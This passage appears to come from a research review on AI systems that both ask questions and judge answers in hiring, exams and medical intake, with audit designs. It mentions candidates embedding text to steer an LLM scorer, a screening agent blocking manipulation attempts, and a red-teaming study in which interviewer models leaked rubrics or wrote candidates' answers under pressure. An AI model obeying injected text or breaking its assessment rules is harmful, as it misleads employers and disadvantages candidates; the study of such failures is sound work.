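Candidates can now get such help live, from software that listens to the question and writes an answer for them to read out. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* describes candidates' use of AI, including these assistants, as an expected part of hiring in 2026. SocialTalent, a recruitment training company, cites a count by the vendor Fabric that shows the share of candidates who cheat rising from 15% in June 2025 to 35% in December 2025. Fabric examined more than 50,000 candidates, but the true rate could be well above or below 35% because the figure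 depends on what Fabric treats as cheating. Better detection would also make the figure rise.

Candidates can also include text in an answer that tries to steer the scorer. This can work because an LLM judge receives both its instructions and the candidate's words as text, and may confuse the two. There seems to be no reliable count of how often candidates try this. Splitting the roles does not by itself prevent it, because a separate judge would read the same text. But when the judge also asks the questions, the candidate can see from its next reply whether the attempt had any effect.

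### Candidates who leave

Some people respond to a judge they dislike by withdrawing. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied 3,296 applicants for three kinds of technology job in the United States, randomly assigning them to a recorded interview, a live interview on Zoom or no interview. For each job, both interviews used the same five fixed questions.

In the group without an interview, 85% clicked a link to confirm that they were still interested. Of those invited to a live interview, 68% stayed, although that group had only 94 people. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% stayed. Dropout was even higher for micro1's AI interview, at about 75%.

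Among applicants in the top quarter by CV score, 40% completed the recorded interview, the same share as among applicants overall. The employer therefore lost more than half of its strongest candidates, and the group that remained was no stronger by this measure. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview, whereas without an interview both sexes continued at about the same rate.

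The prospect of AI scoring does not seem to have been the main reason. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that an AI would evaluate the recording and others that people would. Completion was 3 points lower with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 606 people with suitable skills imagined being invited to an interview. Compared with those invited to a live interview, those invited to a recorded one thought the process less fair and believed that the employer had invited more competitors. An AI interviewer that can question thousands of people a day may well give the same impression.

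### Rehearsed answers or revealed criteria

Asking every applicant the same questions treats them alike, but once earlier applicants have shared the questions, later ones can prepare for them. Goergen and colleagues mention classes that teach people to get past AI hiring filters. Avery and colleagues' questions, such as one about a time when the applicant felt overwhelmed, are easy to rehearse.

Those questions still produced useful scores. Avery and colleagues had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters rate the recorded interviews, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work or held a senior post. Rehearsal evidently had not made the answers worthless, though people who interview well may get jobs for that reason alone. The recruiters also tended, more than the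 AI did, to score later answers much like the first, which would reward a candidate for polishing that first answer.

Adaptive questions are harder to rehearse because the candidate cannot know which detail the interviewer will pick up. Live assistants weaken this advantage because they can invent a detail in response to the follow-up as quickly as the candidate could recall one. Adaptive questions also reveal more about the criteria, and they reveal different things to different candidates. One candidate may mention the Friday messages unprompted, while another confirms them after a hint. If the judge ticks the same box for both, it ignores the fact that the unprompted answer is stronger evidence.

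Employers can reduce that inequality by telling all candidates the general criteria in advance, so that skill at reading hints matters less. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend this in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, and Lakhiwal and colleagues' results suggest that it need not increase deception. Publishing the full rubric, with a description of each level, would be riskier because a coach could turn it into a script.

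The wording of a follow-up can also show applicants what earns credit. "Did you keep the staff informed?" names the behaviour and invites a yes. "What did you do in the week after you learned of the delay?" gives away much less, and the applicant has to bring up the messages, the staff and their worries unprompted. Some honest applicants will still forget to mention the messages, so an interviewer may need to ask the direct question afterwards and have the judge give a bare yes less weight.

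## Systems that split the roles: an oral examination and medical intake

Some teachers are returning to oral examinations, partly because follow-up questions are hard to rehearse for. In a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business, many students handed in polished project reports but could not explain a single decision in them. In response, Ipeirotis and Rizakos built an oral examination in which one AI system asked the questions and three others graded the answers (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, 2026).

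The oral examination was the course's final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took it at home, at any time within nine days. A voice agent asked about their group project and then discussed one of eight business cases from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each graded the transcript, giving 0 to 4 points for problem framing, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. In a second round, each model read the other two models' scores, reasons and supporting quotations, and could revise its own scores. Claude then combined these assessments into a final grade out of 20.

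Grading cost $0.29 per student in autumn and about $0.96 in spring, when a more expensive model wrote the final grade. A $99 monthly subscription covered the calls. A 30-minute examination beyond the subscription's allowance would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would cost about $21 per student.

### Faults in the questioning

In autumn, 31% of the agent's questioning turns contained two or more questions, although its instructions forbade this. In one turn, the agent asked who the user was, what decision the user would make differently, what the product's main metric was and which other metric might get worse. For the spring examinations, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detected such turns and made the agent rewrite them, and the share fell to 11%.

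The agent also reworded questions when students asked it to repeat them, which sometimes changed their meaning. It interrupted students who paused to think. Although instructed to choose a case at random, it chose the same one, about the property company Zillow, in six of the first seven examinations. Earlier students could have told later ones to prepare for that case. In spring, ordinary software drew the case instead, and no case came up in more than 22% of examinations. NYU Stern now offers the system with each student's topics fixed before the call.

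The graders' instructions included a warning about the agent's faults. If the agent had asked several questions at once and the student had answered only some, the graders were to score only the answers given. This protects students from a bad examiner, but the graders still lack the missing answers. Suppose a student names the main metric and skips the question about which other metric might suffer. All three graders may award full marks without evidence that the student could have answered the second question, even if the student skipped it because it was harder.

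Graders are even less likely to notice a topic that the examiner never raised. The published version of the agent's instructions lists questions about metrics, trade-offs, risks and business. It suggests asking about an A/B test (a comparison of two versions of a product on randomly chosen users) only if a student seems lost. Yet experimentation accounted for a fifth of the grade. The agent could raise the topic in the case discussion, where it made up its own questions, but the instructions did not ensure that it would.

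In autumn, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 for experimentation and 3.39 for problem framing. Ipeirotis and Rizakos attribute the low experimentation score to their own teaching, because they had spent too little class time on A/B testing. After they spent more, the experimentation average rose to 2.70 in spring. The teaching probably mattered, but the spring examinations were also longer, averaging 84 messages instead of 58, so the agent had more chances to reach the topic. Counting how many students it asked about experiments would help separate the two explanations. The graders' agreement can't help with this, because all three graders saw only the transcript.

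The examiner also did some judging. Fortune (2026) reports that the examiner gave struggling students clues, along with criticism and positive feedback. Its instructions included the line "Solid defense" to use when moving from the project to the case, however well the student had done. The three graders read these comments in the transcript, so undeserved praise could have influenced them all in the same direction.

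### Agreement before and after discussion

The table compares the graders' scores across all five skills. The last two rows give Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually treat 0.80 as the threshold for good agreement.

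| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores the same, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| All three scores the same, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Scores at least 2 points apart, before discussion | 11% | 1% |
| Scores at least 2 points apart, after discussion | 1% | 0% |
| Alpha before discussion | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha after discussion | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The graders reached the 0.80 threshold only after reading each other's work. Alpha assumes that raters work independently, so the threshold should be applied to the first-round values, and both are well below it.

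A simplified example shows why agreement is weaker evidence after graders discuss a case. Suppose three graders must decide whether a student deserves to pass, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. All three will agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and when they do, they will be right 93% of the time. If they instead discuss each case and the one in the minority always gives way, they will agree every time but be right only 78% of the time, the same as a majority vote without discussion. Real graders who read the same transcript also share some mistakes, so even their first-round agreement is weaker evidence than the 93% suggests.

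Discussion can still make a grade more accurate if one grader points out something that another missed. In one spring examination, a model lowered its score for problem framing because another model's review showed that the student had ignored second-order effects. The first model kept its top score for risk and ethics, quoting the student's plan to refer problems to in-house lawyers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos take such exchanges as a sign of reasoning rather than copying, though they cannot rule out copying. The instructions required evidence from the transcript for every decision, so a model that was copying would probably have supplied a quotation too.

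They also point out that Gemini, the most lenient grader, changed its scores the most. In autumn its average fell by 1.3 points from 16.3 out of 20, while Claude's rose by 0.9 from 13.0 and GPT-5's rose by 0.3 from 13.7. However, Gemini also started furthest from the others, and each model moved roughly half to two thirds of the way towards the three-model average of 14.3. Graders who just moved towards the average, whatever the reviews said, would have produced much the same pattern. The overall average was still 14.3 afterwards, so discussion brought the models' scores closer together without raising or lowering grades overall, although individual students may have gained or lost. A better test would give a grader invented reviews with wrong scores and check whether it moved towards them.

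The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn examinations. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's original ones, so the discussion had moved Gemini away from the instructor's view. After reading the evidence from the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. The instructor may well have been too generous at first, knowing which topics the course had neglected. But this agreement, like the models', came after discussion, so the instructor's first grades are the more independent check. WSN (2026), a student newspaper at NYU, reports Ipeirotis's view that the AI grades were "more consistent" than manual grading, but consistent grades can still be too strict.

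How closely the models agree after discussion also determines which examinations a person reviews. The rule flags an examination if Claude and GPT-5 still differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini's score is more than two points from their midpoint. In spring, it flagged one student out of 37. In autumn, Claude and GPT-5 differed by more than one point for about 36% of students before discussion. Applying the rule to first-round scores would give people far more examinations to review, but it would catch cases where a model abandoned a correct score.

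### What the students thought

Most students answered a survey before receiving their grades (30 in autumn and 32 in spring).

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| The examiner felt like a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| The examination tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| It was more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
| I would prefer a written examination in future | 57% | 53% |

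The improvement in clarity is consistent with the drop in stacked questions, but several things changed between the two terms. In autumn the agent used a clone of a professor's voice, which some students found aggressive. One asked the researchers to "make it less mean", and they switched to a calmer voice for spring.

The finding that 70% of students thought the examination tested their understanding may give too favourable an impression. Half of the autumn students thought the AI examination measured their understanding worse than a written examination would, and only a fifth thought it measured it better. More students complained in spring that adaptive questions were unfair because everyone should face the same difficulty.

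Only two students asked for a new grade, both in autumn, and neither succeeded. Ipeirotis and Rizakos explain that the evidence behind each grade was too specific to dispute, though it covered only the questions the agent had asked.

### An AI that takes the history and a physician who decides

In medicine, splitting the roles can also keep a licensed professional responsible for the decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's medical AI. The system interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A separate agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

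After the interview, the system writes a note for a physician. The note summarises the patient's account and any measurements, lists likely diagnoses with reasons, and proposes a plan. The system also drafts a message to the patient. The physician can read the whole transcript and edit the note and message before either approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patient in each of 60 invented cases three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

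| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

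AMIE did well as an interviewer, but the comparison favours it. The clinicians were used to discussing diagnoses with patients and had no training in interviewing under this rule. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that a good clinician would not ask about every warning symptom on the list. The same version of Gemini that AMIE uses judged whether each diagnosis was correct, although the human raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

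### How separate the physician's judgement is

The physician makes the final decision, but the AI has already done much of the judging. Partway through the interview, AMIE lists possible diagnoses and chooses its next questions to distinguish between them. Another agent then writes the note from the transcript. The inputs described for this agent do not include the list of possible diagnoses, so it judges in something close to a fresh context. But both agents run on the same Gemini model, and the questions in the transcript may reveal what the interviewer suspected, as Ellie's did in the depression interviews.

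A patient who hears a diagnosis during the interview may start to remember or emphasise symptoms that fit it. Guardrailed AMIE's rule against giving advice prevents this problem, because patients can only guess at a diagnosis from its questions.

Reviewing physicians start from a finished diagnosis and an argument for it. Their edits made AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in only 4 of the 60 cases and less appropriate in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 cases when early-career physicians had written the notes and in 10 when nurse practitioners or physician assistants had. AMIE's drafts were better, so they left less room for improvement. Still, reviewers who make good diagnoses worse this often don't provide much protection against AMIE's mistakes.

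Reviewers were better at checking facts. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or got wrong. In one case AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can catch this kind of judgement error by comparing the note with the transcript. But if AMIE had never asked where the pain was, the physician would have had to notice the gap and request another consultation. Several reviewers wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

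The experiment had no group of physicians who made their own diagnosis from the transcript alone before seeing AMIE's, so it cannot show whether the draft helped the reviewers or made them too quick to accept its conclusion. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and an independent diagnosis would reduce that saving.

### A trial with real patients

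*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, which guardrailed AMIE could not do. The clinic's doctors received the transcript and a summary, including those diagnoses, before the appointment.

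A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was among AMIE's suggestions in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Raters who did not know which list was whose found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors', but they considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

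The 90% figure has the same weakness as the graders' agreement after discussion. The doctors had access to AMIE's list before they made a diagnosis, and the patients had seen its suggestions too. Later tests will have settled some diagnoses regardless of expectations, but when doctors diagnose a condition mainly from the patient's account, the recorded diagnosis may partly reflect AMIE's opinion. AMIE's list may also have improved the doctors' own lists, so it is hard to say how AMIE and the doctors would compare if they worked separately.

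Withholding the list from some doctors at random would be a better test. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Whether that study provides such a test depends on what the doctors in each group see before they decide.

### One system that asks, orders tests and diagnoses

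Microsoft's MAI-DxO combines the roles that guardrailed AMIE tries to separate. It asks questions, orders tests and makes the diagnosis, and its results are the strongest evidence so far that one system can do all of this well. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. They come from a simulation that used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and also a second group of emergency cases closer to everyday practice.

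| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, with textbooks and online references for physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, without references for physicians | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These differences are large, and a lack of references explains only a small part of the gap on the hard cases. But the physicians worked alone, and a hospital would often bring in specialists for cases like these.

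An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. MAI-DxO receives a short description of the patient and must request everything else from another model, the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file. Inside MAI-DxO, an LLM plays a panel of physicians with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.

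Unlike a separate judge who receives only a finished transcript, the challenger can object while there is still time to ask another question. If the panel has settled on an infection too early, the challenger can propose a test that would come back negative if the infection were absent. It could therefore prevent an evidence error as well as a judgement error.

The challenger may share the panel's blind spots, however, since the same model plays every role. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, telling models to look for contrary evidence made some more accurate and one less accurate. MAI-DxO did better than LLMs working without the panel, but that comparison tests the whole panel, so it does not show how much the challenger contributed.

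### Why a simulated case does not bluff

The simulation removes many of the ways in which a question can distort an answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that the Gatekeeper reveals a finding only when the system explicitly asks for it. Unlike a real patient, the Gatekeeper has no reason to exaggerate a symptom to get treatment or hide heavy drinking out of embarrassment, and it cannot become anxious because the questions sound serious. If MAI-DxO asks a leading question about the wrong disease, the Gatekeeper can still answer from the file, whereas a patient might agree just to be helpful.

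If a test is missing from the file, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Otherwise, the available results would reveal to MAI-DxO which tests the original doctors ordered, and so what they suspected. But the generated results are only as realistic as the Gatekeeper's model can make them.

MAI-DxO can still make an evidence error by failing to ask for something important, so its high score shows that it often chooses useful questions and tests. The score is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a job applicant who wants to impress it, or a patient whose story changes with the wording of the question. Each case also has an expected diagnosis to find, so a system that keeps looking for a rare disease may do well on the hardest cases but order too many tests for patients who are basically healthy. MAI-DxO's results on the emergency cases are reassuring on this point.

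The experiment also does not show that combining the roles is better than splitting them, because the physicians and the other LLMs asked their own questions and made their own diagnoses too. A direct comparison would be to give a separate judge the evidence that MAI-DxO gathered and measure how often each was right. The judge might correct some premature conclusions, or it might do worse because it could not ask for another test.

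Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose clinic tested AMIE. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the physicians reach their conclusions without seeing MAI-DxO's, agreement between the physicians and the system will be stronger evidence than it was in the AMIE trial.

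## How to design and audit a system that does both

The table compares the main cases so far. The last column rates only the evidence for the failure in that row, so a large and careful trial can still rank low there.

| Case | Who asks | Who judges | What the judge sees | Failure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Murchison* | A judge | The same judge | The hearing, plus memories of a secret session | An impression nobody else could test | One court case |
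| Snyder and Swann's interviews | Students testing a hypothesis | Listeners | Only the answers | One-sided questions made similar people sound different | Random assignment, but a slanted list of questions |
| Mock interrogations | Students who expected guilt or innocence | Other students | A recording | Suspects seemed more defensive if the interrogator expected guilt | Random assignment, low stakes |
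| Police chatbot | GPT-4 | GPT-4, after each answer | The answer and a planted falsehood | Witnesses accepted more false details | Random assignment, but researchers ordered the feedback |
| iBorderCtrl | An avatar | The same system | Facial movements | About a quarter of classifications were wrong | 32 role-players, fixed questions |
| Depression interviews | Ellie or a person | Trained classifiers | Only the interviewer's words | The questions gave away the diagnosis | Strong in the Italian interviews, mixed elsewhere |
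| Gemma and the latitudes | Researchers | An LLM | Its own first answer | It changed its answer less often | Controlled experiment, older model, no interview |
| PSG | Anna | A recruiter who did not ask | Recording, transcript and test results | None clear | Large random trial, but more than the roles differed |
| micro1 | An AI | The same AI, then a recruiter | The whole interview | None measured | Random trials against résumé screening |
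| NYU oral examination | A voice agent | Three LLMs | The transcript, then each other's scores | Stacked questions and a neglected topic | 73 students, no comparison group |
| Guardrailed AMIE | AMIE | A physician | The transcript and a draft diagnosis | Edits made diagnoses worse more often than better | 60 simulated cases |
| MAI-DxO | One system | The same system | The findings it asked for | None measured | Simulated cases that no question can influence |

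The best-supported risk is that the questioner distorts the person's answers. In three of the randomized experiments, changing what the questioner believed or said changed how the people being questioned sounded or what they remembered. Nobody has measured how much interviewers stick to an earlier verdict in real interviews. A developer should therefore work on the questions first, even though adding a separate judge is easier.

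### A fixed core and a cap on follow-ups

The system can limit unequal probing by asking every candidate the same core questions, with at least one for each criterion in the rubric, and capping the follow-ups. In the earlier illustration, four probes instead of one raised the chance of finding a flaw from 30% to 76%. With one core question and at most one follow-up on each topic, the chance rises to no more than 51% (1 − 0.7²). Asking everyone the same number of questions would remove the gap, but people who had already answered fully would get pointless follow-ups.

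A cap on follow-up questions will leave some answers unclear. This may hurt modest candidates most, since they often need to be asked twice before they mention what they did. When an answer is still unclear, the judge should record that evidence is missing rather than mark the person down. A fixed core of questions is also easy to rehearse for, so the follow-ups should ask for details that a prepared script would lack.

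Ordinary software should count the questions and check that the AI has asked at least one about every criterion. NYU's voice agent often asked more than one question at a time despite being instructed to ask only one, so a written instruction is a weak safeguard.

### No praise and no scoring aloud

An interviewer that says "good example" reveals part of its judgement while the candidate still has questions to answer. Forbidding such remarks is simple, but *RoleFUZZER* found that models often break the rule under pressure. It tested three models as job interviewers, with 240 planned conversations of up to eight turns for each model. Another LLM played candidates whose goals conflicted with the interviewer's instructions, such as one who wanted help composing an answer.

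One instruction was to follow a structured assessment. It counted as a clear breach to reveal the rubric, tell candidates how they were doing, or write their answers for them. Brief praise, or naming a quality from the rubric in a follow-up question, counted as a smaller lapse. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one.

| Interviewer | Clear breach | Clear breach or smaller lapse |
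|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 95.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 11.1% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.5% |

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary interviews, because the search kept returning to situations that had already caused a breach. The models are also small or no longer current. The first column is more trustworthy than the second. For the interviewer role, human raters agreed with the automated judge on 89.8% of ratings when only clear breaches counted, but on 60.5% when smaller lapses counted too.

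The breaches clustered in conversations where the candidate changed the subject or tried to take control, and many came early. Qwen had clearly broken the rule under test in 12% of conversations by its first reply and in 35% by its third. A tester who only uses cooperative candidates would miss most of these breaches. Asking an LLM to invent difficult candidates was also not enough, because those candidates covered only 69% of the combinations of behaviour and rule that *RoleFUZZER* set out to test.

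A more reliable design has a second program check each message before the candidate gets it, as guardrailed AMIE does for medical advice. This adds a delay, which matters in a spoken interview, and the program will sometimes block a harmless remark. The conversation may also feel colder. A neutral "thank you" after every answer, good or bad, makes it warmer without revealing how the candidate is doing.

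### What the judge sees, and when

The judge should never see the questioner's provisional score, even if it is relabelled as a colleague's opinion. Hiding the score has almost no downside. The judge may miss a useful observation, such as that the candidate misheard a question, but the questioner can record that as a fact without adding an opinion.

The questions are harder to hide from the judge, who needs them to understand the answers. One compromise is to have the judge assess the answers twice, first with a neutral label in place of each question and then with the full transcript. For example, "Why did you let the delay drag on?" becomes "follow-up about the delay", and a question that invites a yes becomes "asked directly whether they informed the staff".

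If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, a person reads the interview to find out why. The full transcript may have cleared up an ambiguous answer, or a suspicious question may have made a harmless answer look bad. The system should make the two judgements in separate conversations, so that it isn't pushed to make the second agree with the first.

Judging twice doubles the compute needed for judging, which is small for an LLM. The bigger weakness is that a run of labels on one topic also reveals what the questioner suspected.

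### A chance to correct the record

After the interview, candidates should be able to read the transcript, fix transcription errors and add facts they had no chance to mention. For example, an applicant who said "I ran the budget" could explain that they only tracked the spending. Candidates should do this before they see any score, so that they focus on correcting the record rather than disputing the result.

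Strategic candidates will use the chance to correct the transcript to improve their answers, perhaps with an LLM's help. The system can limit this by keeping the original answer next to the correction and labeling both for the judge. The judge should give full weight to a correction of a misheard word, but give an achievement first mentioned in a correction about as much weight as any other prompted claim. Confident people may also correct more than shy ones, so the system should end by asking everyone the same question about what the transcript got wrong.

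### Four agents and a running score

A system can have a separate scoring agent and still let that agent's verdict steer the questions. *CoMAI* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer for university admissions made up of four agents, which are LLMs with separate instructions. One agent writes the questions, another screens the answers for attempts to manipulate the system, a third scores them and the last writes a report. The scoring agent cannot see the candidate's résumé, so a famous school or prize listed there cannot sway its scores.

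In CoMAI, the scoring agent's results go back to the agent that writes the questions, which uses them to choose the difficulty and topic of the next one. If a nervous candidate does badly on the first question and then gets easier ones, good answers to those are weak evidence that the candidate could have handled harder ones. Computerised tests also adapt their difficulty, but they normally use a statistical model to allow for it in the score. CoMAI's final score is a weighted average across qualities such as reasoning and communication. If that average ignores difficulty, an early mistake can inflate a candidate's score by leading to easier questions, or hide an ability the candidate never got to show.

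Sun and colleagues tested CoMAI on 55 students and compared its admission decisions with those of ten senior professors. CoMAI, running on GPT-5-mini, matched the professors 90.47% of the time. Trained student interviewers matched them 71.42% of the time, and a single GPT-5-mini that did every job matched them 60% of the time. The first two percentages are impossible with 55 students but fit a group of 21, with 19 and 15 matches. CoMAI may therefore have matched the professors on only four more candidates than the human interviewers did.

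The experiment also had no version that hid the scores from the questioner, so the feedback could have helped or hurt. The improvement over the single model may come from the separate instructions, the hidden résumé or the screening.

About 95% of CoMAI's questions tested mathematics, logic and reasoning, whereas the professors and student interviewers gave about a quarter of theirs to social, political and open-ended topics. CoMAI's scoring format includes points for communication and collaboration, so those points must have rested on little evidence. An audit of the scoring agent alone would not have revealed this.

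The separate screening agent seems useful. It blocked all of the more than 500 attempts to manipulate the system, while the single model resisted 81.55%. But the agent can give a suspicious answer the minimum score, which makes it partly a judge, so an auditor should check how often it penalises innocent answers.

Designers could separate the roles further by having the scoring agent send the questioner a list of criteria that still lack evidence, without any scores. Stuart and colleagues' results suggest that the questioner would lose little without the scores.

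### Deferring when the evidence is thin

To produce such a list, a judge has to distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence. Alsayed compared four ways for an LLM to decide when to hold back:

- *Points only.* The LLM gives each criterion 1 to 4 points. An average of at least 3 advances the candidate, 1.5 or less rejects them, and anything in between defers the decision.
- *Evidence labels.* The LLM marks each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient.
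- *Labels and quotations.* A program also checks that the passages the LLM quotes really occur in the answer.
- *Labels, quotations and rewording.* The system also defers if equivalent wordings of an answer lead to different decisions.

Coverage is the share of the 216 test answers on which the system made a decision. Disagreement is the share of those decisions that differed from the reference judgements.

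| Method | Coverage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence labels | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) |
| Labels and quotations | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) |
| Labels, quotations and rewording | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) |

No method is best on both measures. Compared with points only, evidence labels led to 46 more decisions and six more disagreements, or about one extra disagreement for every eight extra decisions. That rate might be acceptable for choosing whom to interview again but not for a final rejection. Nearly all the quotations were genuine, so checking them changed little, and a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

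The figures could be quite different in real hiring. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers, and models from the same family made most of the reference judgements, so a shared misreading would count as agreement. The 216 answers also came from only 24 scenarios. In an earlier round with 216 other answers, the full method covered 76.9% of them and disagreed with the reference 9.0% of the time, more than twice the rate in the final test.

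Alsayed adds that deferring only helps if somebody then gathers more evidence. This is a good reason to let the judge contact the questioner, who in a live interview can ask about the missing criterion while the candidate is still there. The extra question should count towards the cap, or candidates with brief answers will get far more probes than anyone else.

### Predicting the verdict from the questions alone

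Zhao and Wei warn that a score for a recruitment system's final output can hide failures earlier in the process. An auditor therefore has to test the system's questions as well as its verdicts, and can start with interviews the employer has already stored.

To test for question leakage, the auditor deletes the answers, along with any words in the questions that repeat them. The auditor then trains a simple text classifier to predict the verdict from the questions in some of the interviews and tests it on the rest. Suppose the system rejects 70% of candidates and the test set has 200 interviews. Always guessing rejection would be right about 70% of the time, give or take 6 points by chance. If the classifier is right 85% of the time, the questions clearly contain information about the verdict.

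The auditor should repeat the test with only the first quarter of the questions, then with the first half. If the verdict is predictable after five of 20 questions, the questioner may have reached its judgment early.

As with Ellie's follow-ups, leakage alone does not prove a fault. The next step is to compare candidates whose answers to a core question were rated equally good by a blind judge but who received different follow-ups. If the follow-ups still predict the verdict, either the questioner reacted to something other than that answer or the follow-ups changed the result. Reading a sample from both groups may show which.

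### Planting a false impression

This audit shows what the system does with a belief that the auditor knows to be unfounded.

1. Write profiles of simulated candidates, each with a fixed list of facts, and have an LLM answer from that list.
2. Before each interview, give the questioner a randomly chosen note that the candidate seems strong or weak, or no note at all.
3. Interview each simulated candidate several times with each note.
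4. Count the follow-ups, the leading questions, the questions about weaknesses and the criteria covered.
5. Have the system's own judge score each interview, then have a judge who never saw the note score the same transcript.

Suppose the system's own judge gives an average score of 70 after the favourable note and 58 after the unfavourable one, while the blind judge gives 67 and 62. The facts were the same, so the blind judge's gap of 5 points must come from the questioning. The other 7 points come from the system's own judge, whose scores may be affected by the note itself or by suspicion carried over from the questioning. Scoring the answers again with neutral question labels would show how much of the 5 points comes from the wording of the questions and how much from the answers they produced.

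The auditor can also create the impression during the interview by having the simulated candidate give a damaging answer and later disprove it. The disproved answer should not lower the final score.

Simulated candidates do not get nervous when the questions turn hostile, so these tests probably underestimate the effect on people. Paid volunteers with a prepared life story would be more realistic. Auditors should not run these tests on real applicants, because a false note could keep someone from getting a job.

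### Counting the probes

For every candidate, the auditor records the number of follow-ups on each topic, the speaking time, the interruptions and whether the interview ended early. Raw averages can mislead because short answers naturally lead to more follow-ups, so it is better to compare candidates whose first answers a blind judge rated equally.

Suppose that, among people whose first answer scored 3 out of 5, women receive 2.4 follow-ups on average and men receive 1.5. If there are enough interviews to rule out chance, the auditor should investigate what the questioner was reacting to, perhaps an accent, a hesitation or a word in the CV. The number of follow-ups does not show which group benefited from them, so the auditor also has to compare the scores with and without the extra answers.

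### Rescoring with the earlier verdict hidden

An auditor can test for self-consistency pressure without new interviews by having the same model score each stored transcript several times with the provisional score visible and several times with it hidden. Repetition is necessary because a model can give different scores to the same text by chance.

A real provisional score usually agrees with the transcript, so hiding it may change little even if the judge relies on it heavily. The auditor should therefore also show the judge false provisional scores, raised or lowered at random. These random changes contain no information about the candidate, so they would not affect the final score if the judge used only the transcript. If raising the provisional score by 10 points raises the final score by 4 on average, the judge is relying on the provisional score.

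### Crossing two questioners with two judges

The most direct test of whether asking affects judging uses two systems, A and B, that can each do both jobs. The auditor randomly assigns candidates to A or B for the interview, then has both systems score every interview. In the notation below, the first letter is the questioner and the second is the judge, so AB is the average score that B gives to A's interviews.

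conflict effect = (AA − AB) − (BA − BB)

The scores in this example are invented.

| | A judges | B judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| B asks | 65 | 64 | 1 |

A's scores are 6 points higher than B's when A asked the questions, but only 1 point higher when B asked them, so the conflict effect is (72 − 66) − (65 − 64) = 5 points. General leniency cannot explain the difference, because it would raise A's scores equally in both rows. Better questions from A cannot explain it either, because they would raise both scores in the first row.

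Assigning people to interviewers at random matters even though both judges score the same interviews. Suppose A mostly interviews experienced people and, as a judge, scores experienced people generously. The first row would then show a large difference even if it made no difference who asked the questions. If only one judge scores each interview, the auditor also has to assign the judges at random.

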